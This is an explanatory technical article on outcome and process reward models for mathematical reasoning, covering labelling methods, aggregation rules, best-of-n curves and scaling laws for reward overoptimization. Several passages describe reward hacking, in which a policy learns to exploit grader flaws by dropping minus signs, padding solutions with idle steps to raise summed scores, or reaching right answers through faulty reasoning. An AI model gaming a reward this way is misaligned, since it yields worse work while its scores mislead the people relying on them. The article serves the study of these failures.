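# Overoptimization of outcome and process reward models in mathematical reasoning

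## How reward models grade mathematical solutions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. In mathematical reasoning, the output is a written solution, usually several lines of working that end in an answer, and the score estimates how good it is. Developers use the scores to pick one solution out of many candidates and to train a language model to write solutions that score higher. Both uses work only to the extent that the score tracks real success. Under strong enough selection or training, the score from an imperfect reward model can keep rising while the solutions get worse, which is called overoptimization. An outcome reward model learns from whether each solution reached the right final answer, and a process reward model learns from whether each step was right. Step-level supervision usually costs more, but one argument for it is that it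 might resist overoptimization better. Whether it does has to be tested, and the result depends partly on how developers build the two kinds of model.

A solution to a grade-school math problem can have correct arithmetic in every step and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose a bird flies south for 10 hours at 30 miles per hour, then north for 2 hours at 18, then south again for 5 hours at 22, and the problem asks how far apart its two homes are. A correct solution takes four steps: 10 × 30 = 300 miles south; 2 × 18 = 36 miles north; 5 × 22 = 110 miles south; 300 − 36 + 110 = 374 miles. An incorrect solution has the same first three steps but adds the 36 miles north instead of subtracting them, which gives 300 + 36 + 110 = 446 miles. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes this incorrect solution among ten randomly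 drawn outputs of its most accurate system, which sampled 96 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose among them.

The language model that writes the solutions is the *policy*. The *final-answer check* compares a solution's last number with the known answer, so it passes 374 and fails 446. It needs an answer key, so it works on training problems and benchmarks but not on a new problem that nobody has solved. A reward model (many papers call it a *verifier*) can grade solutions without an answer key. An *outcome reward model*, or ORM, gives the whole solution one score, and its training labels come from the final-answer check. A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores every step. A good PRM would score the first three steps of the 446 solution high and the fourth low.

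In *best-of-n* selection, the policy writes n solutions to a problem and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards and adjusts the policy's parameters to make highly rewarded solutions more likely. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates solutions with a dropped minus sign. The flaw will seldom matter with four samples, but four thousand will include many of the mistakes the policy can make, and best-of-n will keep whichever one the reward model overrates most. Reinforcement learning can make the mistake permanent, since a policy rewarded for dropping minus signs will learn to drop them. This learned use of a flaw in the reward model is called *reward hacking*.

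### Training an outcome reward model

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set out the ORM recipe that most later work builds on. They wrote it for GSM8K, their dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on the training problems and their human-written solutions for two epochs, that is, two passes through the data. This model is the policy.
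2. Sample 100 solutions from the policy for each training problem.
3. Label each solution 1 if it passes the final-answer check and 0 if it fails.
4. Train a second language model for one epoch on the labelled solutions, to predict the label after every token (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

At test time, the policy generates 100 solutions to each new problem and the system returns the one with the highest score. With about 7,500 training problems, the method produces about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them.

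Training stops after two epochs because longer training makes the policy's samples more alike. The policy's single best guess gets slightly better, but its *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 samples is right, goes down. Coverage matters because the reward model needs varied examples to learn from, and because no selection rule can find a right solution that the policy never wrote.

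An ORM can also be trained to predict after every token. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the general training objective as the sum of Loss(y, r(t)) over all tokens t in a solution, where y is the solution's label, r(t) is the prediction after token t, and the loss is either squared error or cross-entropy. Every token in a solution carries the same label, so the line "10 × 30 = 300 miles south" counts as a 1 in the 374 solution and as a 0 in the 446 solution. Under either loss, the best prediction after that line is the fraction of solutions with this opening that end in the right answer. Part-way through a solution, an ORM's score therefore estimates the chance that the policy will go on to reach the right answer. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such an estimate a value function. The score assesses a complete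 solution only after the last token.

Cobbe and colleagues compared this design with an ORM that predicts only once, at the end of the solution. The token-level model learned more slowly at first, then overtook the solution-level model, which soon began to overfit. They guessed that the extra predictions push the model to judge the reasoning throughout the solution instead of just memorizing right answers. Regularization explained part of the advantage. With dropout, a standard method that reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, the solution-level model reached a similar accuracy.

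Cobbe and colleagues also found that the ORM gave no benefit on small training sets, which they attributed to overfitting to the answers. A large policy with a small reward model did much better than a small policy with a large reward model. They took the usefulness of a small grader as a hint that ORMs often rely on fairly coarse cues about which solutions look right. Such a grader should do well on typical samples and badly on unusual ones. Consistent with this, accuracy began to fall once they sampled more than a few hundred solutions per problem.

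### Step labels from people

Step labels are harder to get than outcome labels because no simple program can check whether a line of informal reasoning is correct. The direct solution is to pay people to read and label each step.

Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a solution from their policy, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A mistake counted as major if the step stated something false, or if no one could reach the correct solution without undoing it. Steps before that point were labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect", so each label records whether the work *so far* is right. They chose problems on which the policy's most common answer was wrong, so as not to use annotators' time on easy cases. After removing about a fifth of the data for quality reasons, they had 1,560 solutions to 530 problems,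 with 9,856 step labels. Because this is very little data for training a large model, they started their PRM from the parameters of a trained ORM.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked at a far larger scale and with harder problems, from the MATH dataset of competition mathematics. Their training set, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they were not tied to one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a screening set.

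Each step was labeled "positive" if it was correct, reasonable and moved toward the solution, "neutral" if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and "negative" otherwise. Labeling stopped at the first negative step in a solution. The PRM then learned to predict the label as a single token at the end of each step, so it can score every step in one pass over a finished solution.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error partly to limit cost and partly to make step labels easier to compare with outcome labels. For a fully correct solution, both kinds of label give the same information, that every step is correct. For a wrong solution, both show that there is a mistake, but only step labels show where. In the 446 solution, an ORM gets a label of zero on all four lines, although three are correct, while a PRM gets positive labels on those three and a negative label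 on the line that drops the sign. Most samples on hard problems contain some error, so knowing only that a solution is wrong is nearly uninformative. Lightman and colleagues think this difference in credit assignment explains most of what PRMs gain.

### Step labels from rollouts

Most research groups cannot collect human labels on this scale. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with sampling. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had a language model, the completer, write several continuations to the end, called rollouts. The final-answer check then grades each rollout. The *soft* label is the fraction that reach the right answer, and the *hard* label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does. If the completer continues eight times from the bird's third step and reaches the correct answer, 374, six times, the soft label is 0.75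 and the hard label is 1. With eight rollouts per step and hard labels, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without anyone reading them.

The scheme explicitly defines a good step as one with the *potential* to lead to the correct answer, which is different from being correct. A short calculation shows how much the two can differ. If p is the probability that the completer finishes correctly from a given step, the soft label estimates p, and the hard label equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of rollouts.

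If the completer recovers from a faulty step one time in ten, say by redoing the sum without comment, at least one rollout succeeds and the step is labeled "good" 34% of the time with N = 4 and 57% of the time with N = 8. If the completer succeeds only one time in twenty from a correct step in a very hard problem, all the rollouts fail 66% of the time with N = 8, and the step enters the training data as an error. More rollouts make it less likely that correct steps are labeled as errors, but more likely that faulty steps are labeled "good". The soft label avoids this tradeoff, but it measures the completer's probability of success, so correct steps get low labels wherever the problem is hard for the completer.

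A soft rollout label and an ORM's mid-solution score both estimate the chance of eventual success. The rollout label is less noisy because it averages several endings, while an ORM is trained on one ending per solution. In what it measures, though, a PRM with rollout labels is closer to an ORM than to a PRM with human labels.

Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 GSM8K steps that they graded by hand. Agreement for hard labels peaked at 86% with N = 4 rollouts. They attributed the decline at higher N to false positives, which are expected to increase with more rollouts. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as N grew. The 86% was measured under favourable conditions, because GSM8K problems are easy for a strong completer and this one had trained on the questions used in the check. A completer trained without those questions produced clearly worse labels.

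In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen group gave the labels a harder test. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on different labels: those from rollouts on 860,000 solutions, a large language model's judgments of each step in the same solutions, the human labels of PRM800K, and the public Math-Shepherd data. Their main test was ProcessBench, in which a grader must identify the first faulty step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on sound ones, so a grader cannot score well by passing or failing everything. They also measured best-of-8 accuracy on seven benchmarks.

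| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels gave by far the highest ProcessBench score with the least data. However, PRM800K also contains different problems and solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The two middle rows differ only in labelling, and there the judge's labels led to a score about six points higher than the rollout labels did. That gap came from the hard problems. On GSM8K, the rollout labels gave the better score, 74.0 against 60.9.

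On ProcessBench's olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench, the PRM with the new rollout labels accepted only 41% of the fully sound solutions, while the PRM with human labels accepted 87%. This is the error one would expect from a grader trained on many correct steps labelled 0 because no rollout happened to succeed. The PRM with Math-Shepherd's labels made the opposite error on the same problems, accepting 94% of sound solutions and catching only 7% of the errors. Whether rollout labels make a PRM too strict or too lenient seems to depend on the completer and the problems.

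Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on these solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all of the judge's labels, which suggests that the discarded solutions had added little but noise. They also tried stricter cut-offs for the hard label, requiring more of the rollouts to succeed before calling a step correct, and every stricter cut-off made the PRM worse.

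The last column of the table casts doubt on judging reward models by best-of-n alone. The PRM with human labels, which is the best at finding errors, scores a point below the PRM with the new rollout labels, and a majority vote over the eight answers beats all four models with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-n checking only the final answer. Their policy often reached right answers through faulty steps, more often as problems got harder, and a PRM that correctly marks such solutions down can lose accuracy on this measure. The explanation is plausible, but the differences are only about a point and the comparison covers one policy.

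The PRMs described so far are discriminative, meaning that they output only a number for each step. A more recent design, the generative PRM, writes out a check of each step in words before giving its verdict, and it needs far fewer labels. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, had a reasoning model write such checks for solutions from PRM800K, kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels, and fine-tuned a generative PRM on those. The method still needs human step labels to filter the checks, but the 1,000 checks used only about 8,000 of them, roughly 1% of the dataset. The resulting PRM beat a discriminative PRM trained on all of PRM800K by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench.

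### From step scores to one score

A PRM scores each step, but best-of-n requires one score per solution, so an *aggregation rule* combines the step scores. Four rules are common: the product of the step scores, their minimum, the last score, and the sum. The choice of rule can change which solution is selected.

The following scores for the bird problem are invented. The correct four-step solution gets 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. The 446 solution gets 0.99 for each of its first three steps and 0.65 for the incorrect addition. A third candidate is the correct solution with four harmless lines added before the end, such as "the bird has now flown south and then north". Each added line gets 0.95.

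| Solution | Steps | Product | Minimum | Last | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 374 miles | 4 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.70 |
| Wrong, 446 miles | 4 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 3.62 |
| Right, with four idle lines | 8 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 7.50 |

The product penalizes length because every factor below 1 lowers it, so the padded correct solution scores below the wrong one. The sum rewards length and gives the padded solution about twice the score of the concise one. Adding idle lines to the *wrong* solution would also raise its sum, and a policy can learn to exploit this during reinforcement learning, as Gao and colleagues observed. The minimum does not depend on length, but it reflects only the worst step. A solution with four doubtful steps at 0.65 has the same minimum as one with a single such step, although the first solution's product is only 0.18.

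Lightman and colleagues preferred the product of the step scores because it is easy to interpret. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. They noted that the product is slightly biased against long solutions and compared it with the minimum score, using each to choose the best of 1,860 samples for each of 500 problems. With neutral steps counted as positive, choosing by the product gave correct solutions to 78.2% of the problems, and choosing by the minimum 77.6%. With neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The first gap is only three problems, so the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer either rule. Wang and colleagues used the minimum.

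Multiplying step scores is not meaningful for PRMs trained on rollout labels. Each score estimates the chance of eventual success, so the last score already accounts for the whole solution, and multiplying counts the same doubt repeatedly. If the policy solves a problem half the time regardless of what it has written so far, five steps scored at 0.5 multiply to 0.03, although the true chance of success is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for PRMs trained on rollout labels, and the product or minimum for those trained on labels from people or a judge.

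Their data only partly support this. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, their own PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels averaged 65.4% with the last score, 64.9% with the minimum and 64.3% with the product. The PRM trained on human labels did worst with the last score, as they had expected. But the last score was not the best rule for any of three PRMs that other groups had trained on rollout labels and released, and one of these did nearly two points better with the product. The theoretical argument is sound for a PRM that has learned its labels perfectly, which real PRMs evidently have not done.

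### Faults that carry no penalty

Labels can only discourage the faults they mark as bad, so each labelling method leaves certain faults unpenalized. Strong optimization is likely to make solutions worse in those respects.

Outcome labels fail to catch *unsound solutions*, which reach the right answer through a faulty step. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a policy trained only on the final-answer check. The task was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The policy correctly found six masks a day, but then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the right answer, 12. The final-answer check labels this solution 1, so an ORM trains on it as a correct solution. Even when Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned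 a policy on human-written solutions and took a majority vote, 11.4% of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

Rollout labels close little of this gap, because a faulty step is labeled good if the completer can still reach the answer from it. Zhang and colleagues tested how often various PRMs located the error in the 521 unsound solutions in ProcessBench. Their 7-billion-parameter model located 3.8% of the errors when trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, 38.2% when trained on human labels, and 53.9% when trained on labels that had passed their agreement filter. These averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from the hardest set, but human labels also do better than rollout labels on the hardest set alone, at 28.2% against 1.2%. Four of the released PRMs they examined gave their lowest step score to the final step, which states the answer, in more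 than 40% of solutions. If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, the lowest one determines it, and if it is their product, the lowest one largely does, so these PRMs choose among solutions much as an ORM would.

Human step labels penalize faulty steps but can miss steps that are correct but useless. Lightman and colleagues labeled such steps "neutral" but counted them as positive when scoring. A solution that restates the problem ten times in true sentences and never gets anywhere therefore contains no negative step. In an early phase of their data collection, annotators extended solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. Best-of-n selection limits the harm when it ranks solutions by the product of their step scores, because each idle step slightly lowers the product. If the reward is the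 sum of the step scores, each idle step increases it.

### What outcome reward models learn

ORMs are trained to judge answers and PRMs to judge reasoning, but an ORM's predictions can also track whether the reasoning is correct. Uesato and colleagues compared their ORM's predictions after each step with two sets of labels, using a validation set of 162 solutions with 913 human-labelled steps. The predictions agreed with the outcome labels, on which the ORM was trained, 77% of the time, and with the step labels, which were not used in its training, 85% of the time.

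Part of this agreement with the step labels arises because an ORM scores each step without access to later ones. In the bird example, the first three steps are correct, so a sensible ORM will predict success. If the fourth step then drops the sign, those three predictions agree with the step labels and disagree with the outcome label. This can't fully explain the agreement, because Uesato and colleagues got similar results when they looked at the final step alone. Their explanation is that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than predicting the outcome directly, which would require the ORM to solve the problem internally and compare answers. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier reported a case consistent with this, in which an ORM gave a low score to a solution with a faulty explanation and a right answer, which the final-answer check would have passed.

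If ORMs do check steps, choosing solutions by ORM score should also filter out unsound ones. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with a wrong step fell from 11.4% under majority voting to 4.4% with ORM selection and 3.5% with PRM selection. The annotators disagreed often enough that the gap between the two reward models means little.

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalizing from grade-school arithmetic, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer and checking the final answer is therefore already a fair test of the reasoning. That check is a poorer test on harder problems, but ORMs still learn something about steps there. Zhang and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter ORM on ProcessBench by scoring each solution up to every step in turn. It reached an F1 of 38.9, higher than six PRMs from other groups. All six were much smaller, and at least three were trained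 on rollout labels. Zhang and colleagues' own 72-billion-parameter PRM, trained on labels on which the rollouts and the judge agreed, reached 78.3.

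## Measuring how accuracy changes with the number of samples

Researchers look for overoptimization by plotting accuracy against n, the number of solutions that best-of-n selection chooses from. They use this plot because overoptimization depends on how a reward model grades the few solutions it scores highest out of many, while tests like ProcessBench measure how well it grades typical solutions. If the curve rises and then falls, the *peak n* is the value of n at which accuracy is highest.

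### Estimating the curve from one pool of solutions

The procedure has four steps.

1. Sample a large pool of N solutions to each test problem.
2. Score every solution with the reward model, and mark it right or wrong with the final-answer check.
3. For each n from 1 to N, estimate how often the highest-scored of n solutions is right, and average over the problems.
4. Plot the result beside coverage, majority-vote accuracy and the mean score of the selected solutions.

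Coverage is the upper limit on the accuracy of any selection method. Majority voting shows the accuracy that the same samples give without a reward model, and the mean score shows how much improvement the reward model predicts.

An efficient way to do step 3 is to average the result over every possible subset of n answers from the pool, as *WebGPT* does (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, a paper on a question-answering system that searches the web). Each subset is a random sample of size n from the policy, so the average is an unbiased estimate. The experimenter could also sample n new solutions, note whether the winner is right, and repeat, but every trial would use up n solutions and the experimenter would have to start again for each n.

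A formula makes it unnecessary to list the subsets. Rank the N solutions from the highest score to the lowest. The solution at rank i wins when the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the N − i solutions ranked below it. Its probability of winning is therefore

C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities over the right solutions gives the estimated accuracy on that problem.

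Suppose the policy writes five solutions which, from highest score to lowest, are wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong. With n = 2 there are 10 possible pairs. The solution at rank 2 has the higher score in three of them and the one at rank 3 in two, so accuracy is 5/10, or 50%. The table gives the results for every n when the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the three wrong solutions have different answers, and ties in the vote are broken at random.

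| n | Best-of-n accuracy | Coverage | Majority vote | Mean score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 40% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 70% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

A second sample raises accuracy because the right solutions outscore two of the three wrong ones. Further samples lower it because they make the draw more likely to include the top-ranked solution, which is wrong. With n = 5, the draw always includes that solution, although a majority vote over the same five solutions gets the right answer.

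The mean score rises throughout because an extra candidate can raise the highest score but never lower it, so the rise is not evidence of better solutions. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) points out that if a grader's scores also vary randomly from one reading to the next, the highest score rises with n even when all the candidates are equally good. In that case, an unbiased estimate of the winner's average score requires scores that were not used in the selection. The experimenter can hold back at least one score for every candidate or score the winner again.

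The accuracy estimate is least certain near n = N. When n is much smaller than N, the pool contains many separate groups of n solutions, and averaging over them reduces the effect of chance. When n = N, there is only one group, so the estimate for each problem is either 0% or 100%. If the top two solutions in the example swapped ranks, accuracy at n = 5 would rise from 0% to 100%, while accuracy at n = 1 would stay at 40%.

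Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, prove that when accuracy at n samples is estimated from a pool of N solutions, the variance of the estimate for one problem is at most n/(2eN) + (n/N)² + 1/N, where e is about 2.718. For n = 100 and a pool of 3,200 solutions, this bound is 0.007. At n = 3,200, the same pool provides only a single right-or-wrong result, whose variance can be as high as 0.25. Every point in the last part of the curve also depends on the same few top-ranked solutions, so that part can look smooth and still be wrong. The remedy is to use a pool several times larger than the largest n of interest.

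### The peak at 400 samples

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues measured how accuracy on GSM8K changed as an ORM chose among more solutions per problem. Their policy and ORM each had 6 billion parameters, and they trained the ORM on 100 samples per training problem. They then tested it on roughly 1,000 problems, with up to 3,200 solutions for each. Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the reward model. The 100 solutions they usually used already gave most of the benefit with modest compute.

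The peak came at n = 400, four times the number of samples per problem in the ORM's training data, so selection need not start to fail as soon as n exceeds that number. Otherwise, this curve is little help in predicting where other peaks will occur, because it comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of fairly easy problems.

Errors in the dataset are unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy. When workers re-solved some of the finished GSM8K problems, they disagreed about the answer to 1.7% of them. Faulty problems like these limit the accuracy any system can reach, whatever the number of samples.

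The same rise and fall can appear on harder problems with a much weaker policy. In a small informal experiment, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters wrote solutions to MATH problems, and a classifier chose among them. The classifier, a kind of ORM, was trained on about 15,000 pairs of solutions, each pair containing one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. On held-out problems, accuracy often rose and then fell as n increased. The experiment shows that the effect is easy to produce with small models, but it doesn't measure how large the effect would be with strong ones.

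### A scale for the strength of selection

Reinforcement learning has no n, so comparing it with best-of-n requires another measure of how hard a system optimizes the score. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection or training has moved the distribution of solutions from that of the original policy. Its unit, the nat, comes from using natural logarithms. For best-of-n it is

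KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the policy's solutions that score lower than a given solution. Under the original policy, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A solution beats n − 1 others with probability u^(n−1), so selection makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the selected solutions, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the highest of n samples, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

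The result depends only on n, not on the reward model, as long as no two solutions tie. Ties can matter on easy problems. For example, if a policy wrote the same solution every time, selection would change nothing and the true KL divergence would be zero for every n.

On this scale, n = 100 is 3.6 nats, Cobbe and colleagues' peak at n = 400 is 5.0 nats, and the end of their curve at n = 3,200 is 7.1 nats. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats. A logarithmic scale suits best-of-n because doubling n has the same effect at any starting value, with one of the new solutions being the best in the larger set half the time.

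### The shape of the curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for equations that describe these curves. They studied a language model responding to general instructions, where true success means human approval. Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the truth. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

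Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold score over the original policy. They found that

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β describes how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n equation using data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The equation also fit the new data, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning equation at small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

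The best-of-n equation is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at n = 400, best-of-100 would achieve 98% of the maximum gain over a single sample, and best-of-3,200 would achieve 96%. Accuracy would return to its starting point only after more than a billion samples. These figures are illustrative, not fitted to GSM8K data, but they suggest that accuracy can change so little around the peak that an experiment can easily miss it or put it in the wrong place.

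Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they were less prone to overoptimization. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but the true scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

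KL divergence was a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, and also further before the gold score fell. This is partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. If training switched a policy from American to British spelling, the KL divergence would grow while the quality of its answers stayed the same. A peak at 5 nats under best-of-n therefore does not imply that reinforcement learning should stop at 5 nats. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

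### Checked success instead of simulated success

In mathematics, checking the final answer can replace the gold reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that, in their design, a proxy might agree with the gold model more than it would with people, because reward models may resemble one another. Checking against an answer key avoids this problem because the key does not share a reward model's errors.

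Checked accuracy also differs from a reward score. It can't fall below 0% or rise above coverage, whereas the parabola eventually drops without limit, so the parabola must fail to fit accuracy for large enough n. On a single problem, best-of-n accuracy can head towards 100% or 0%, depending on whether the solutions that the reward model scores highest are right. In one set of results that Sarkar and Baichoo plot for MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the curves for individual problems are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, while their average rises smoothly.

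The parabola still works within the range that experiments usually cover. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*) fitted it to the checked accuracy of 14 publicly available reward models on MATH500, with n up to 1,024, and found that it matched the results well.

### How training data limits the gain

Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of training data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer trains the reward model on M comparisons and lets the policy move K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

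√min(log M, K).

The minimum appears because the gain has two limits, and the lower one applies. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves only K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its reward model is. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which only some fraction p is relevant to any given prompt. No method can use the comparisons to find a response better than the best relevant one, so the average gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

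Gao, Schulman and Hilton's equations describe a peak after someone has measured it, whereas under the new law the KL budget should grow with the data, in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one adds only the risk of overoptimization. For best-of-n, where KL is close to log n − 1, the theory implies that the largest useful n grows at a rate between √M and M, where M is the amount of data, while the gain grows far more slowly.

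Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n up to n = 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, only slightly more than log M (99.0%), while √M explained 80% and M 57%. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The results are strong evidence that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

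The theory also sets an upper limit on the gain but does not describe the decline beyond it, so it supplements the older equations. Its experiments again used simulated success and comparisons between responses, whereas ORMs and PRMs for mathematics usually learn from right-or-wrong labels, so applying the law to them is an extrapolation.

### Right answers from unsound solutions

Because the final-answer check passes unsound solutions, the accuracy curve overstates how often every step of the selected solution is correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* by having people read the selected solutions step by step (the "false positives" are the unsound solutions). For best-of-n, they used policies with 70 and 72 billion parameters, a 72-billion-parameter ORM, and 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult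 American competition for school students. They also tested step-by-step searches guided by a PRM on 100 problems from MATH.

Annotators counted a solution as unsound if it skipped essential steps or contained faulty logic, miscalculations or misunderstood concepts, but they ignored slips that had no bearing on the answer. In one example, the policy had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gave the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847 but still got the right answer, 3. In another, it wrote out a plan for deriving a formula, never derived it, and then stated the correct answer, 245.

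Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples under both the automatic check and the human audit, but the audited accuracy was lower at every sample count. The share of right answers that came from unsound solutions was larger on harder problems and for general-purpose models than for models specialized in mathematics. A specialized model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a general-purpose one with 70 billion.

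When annotators required sound reasoning, coverage fell more than best-of-n accuracy did, and the gap between them became much smaller. With enough attempts, a policy will sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and coverage based on answers alone counts each such problem as solved. Better reward models therefore have less room to improve results than that coverage suggests, because for some problems the policy never wrote a sound solution for them to select.

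Human audits, unlike the final-answer check, credit a PRM for rejecting unsound solutions. But audits are slow, and language models do not yet appear to be a dependable substitute. Wang, Yang and colleagues collected 453 audited solutions as a test, and even GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, did poorly at identifying the unsound ones.

### Predicting results from a fixed test

Plotting a full curve takes a lot of computation. For 500 problems and n up to 1,024, a reward model has to score more than 500,000 solutions. Developers often use a fixed test such as RewardBench instead. Its mathematics section pairs one right and one wrong solution to each problem and measures how often the reward model gives the right one a higher score.

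Kim and colleagues compared test scores of this kind with the results of using the reward models. The table shows six of their 14 reward models, used with a 7-billion-parameter policy. They designed the "six-solution test", which uses three right and three wrong solutions from a variety of language models. A reward model passes only if it scores every right solution above every wrong one. The last two columns give accuracy on MATH500 after best-of-64 selection and after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

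| Reward model | RewardBench design | Six-solution test | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 79.9 | 39.4 | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 34.1 | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 31.3 | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 18.6 | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 14.8 | 13.9 | 37.0% | not tested |
| OASST-Pythia-1.4B | 95.1 | 8.1 | 26.2% | 26.0% |

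OASST-Pythia scored 95.1 on the RewardBench design but came last in actual use. The style of the solutions explains much of the gap. In the RewardBench design, people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, which tended to be longer, so a reward model can score well by preferring short solutions. When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions in its own, more detailed style, OASST-Pythia's score fell to 20.2.

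Kim and colleagues also calculated how well each test design predicts what they call the degree of overoptimization. They fit one curve to the success that the reward model predicts and another to actual success, then divide the area between the curves by the area under the actual one. Across the reward models, scores on the RewardBench design explained about 3% of the variation in this measure for one policy and 1% for another, while scores on the six-solution test explained 94% and 84%. The measure's name is somewhat misleading because it captures how far the reward model's predictions exceed the results, which can be large even if accuracy never falls.

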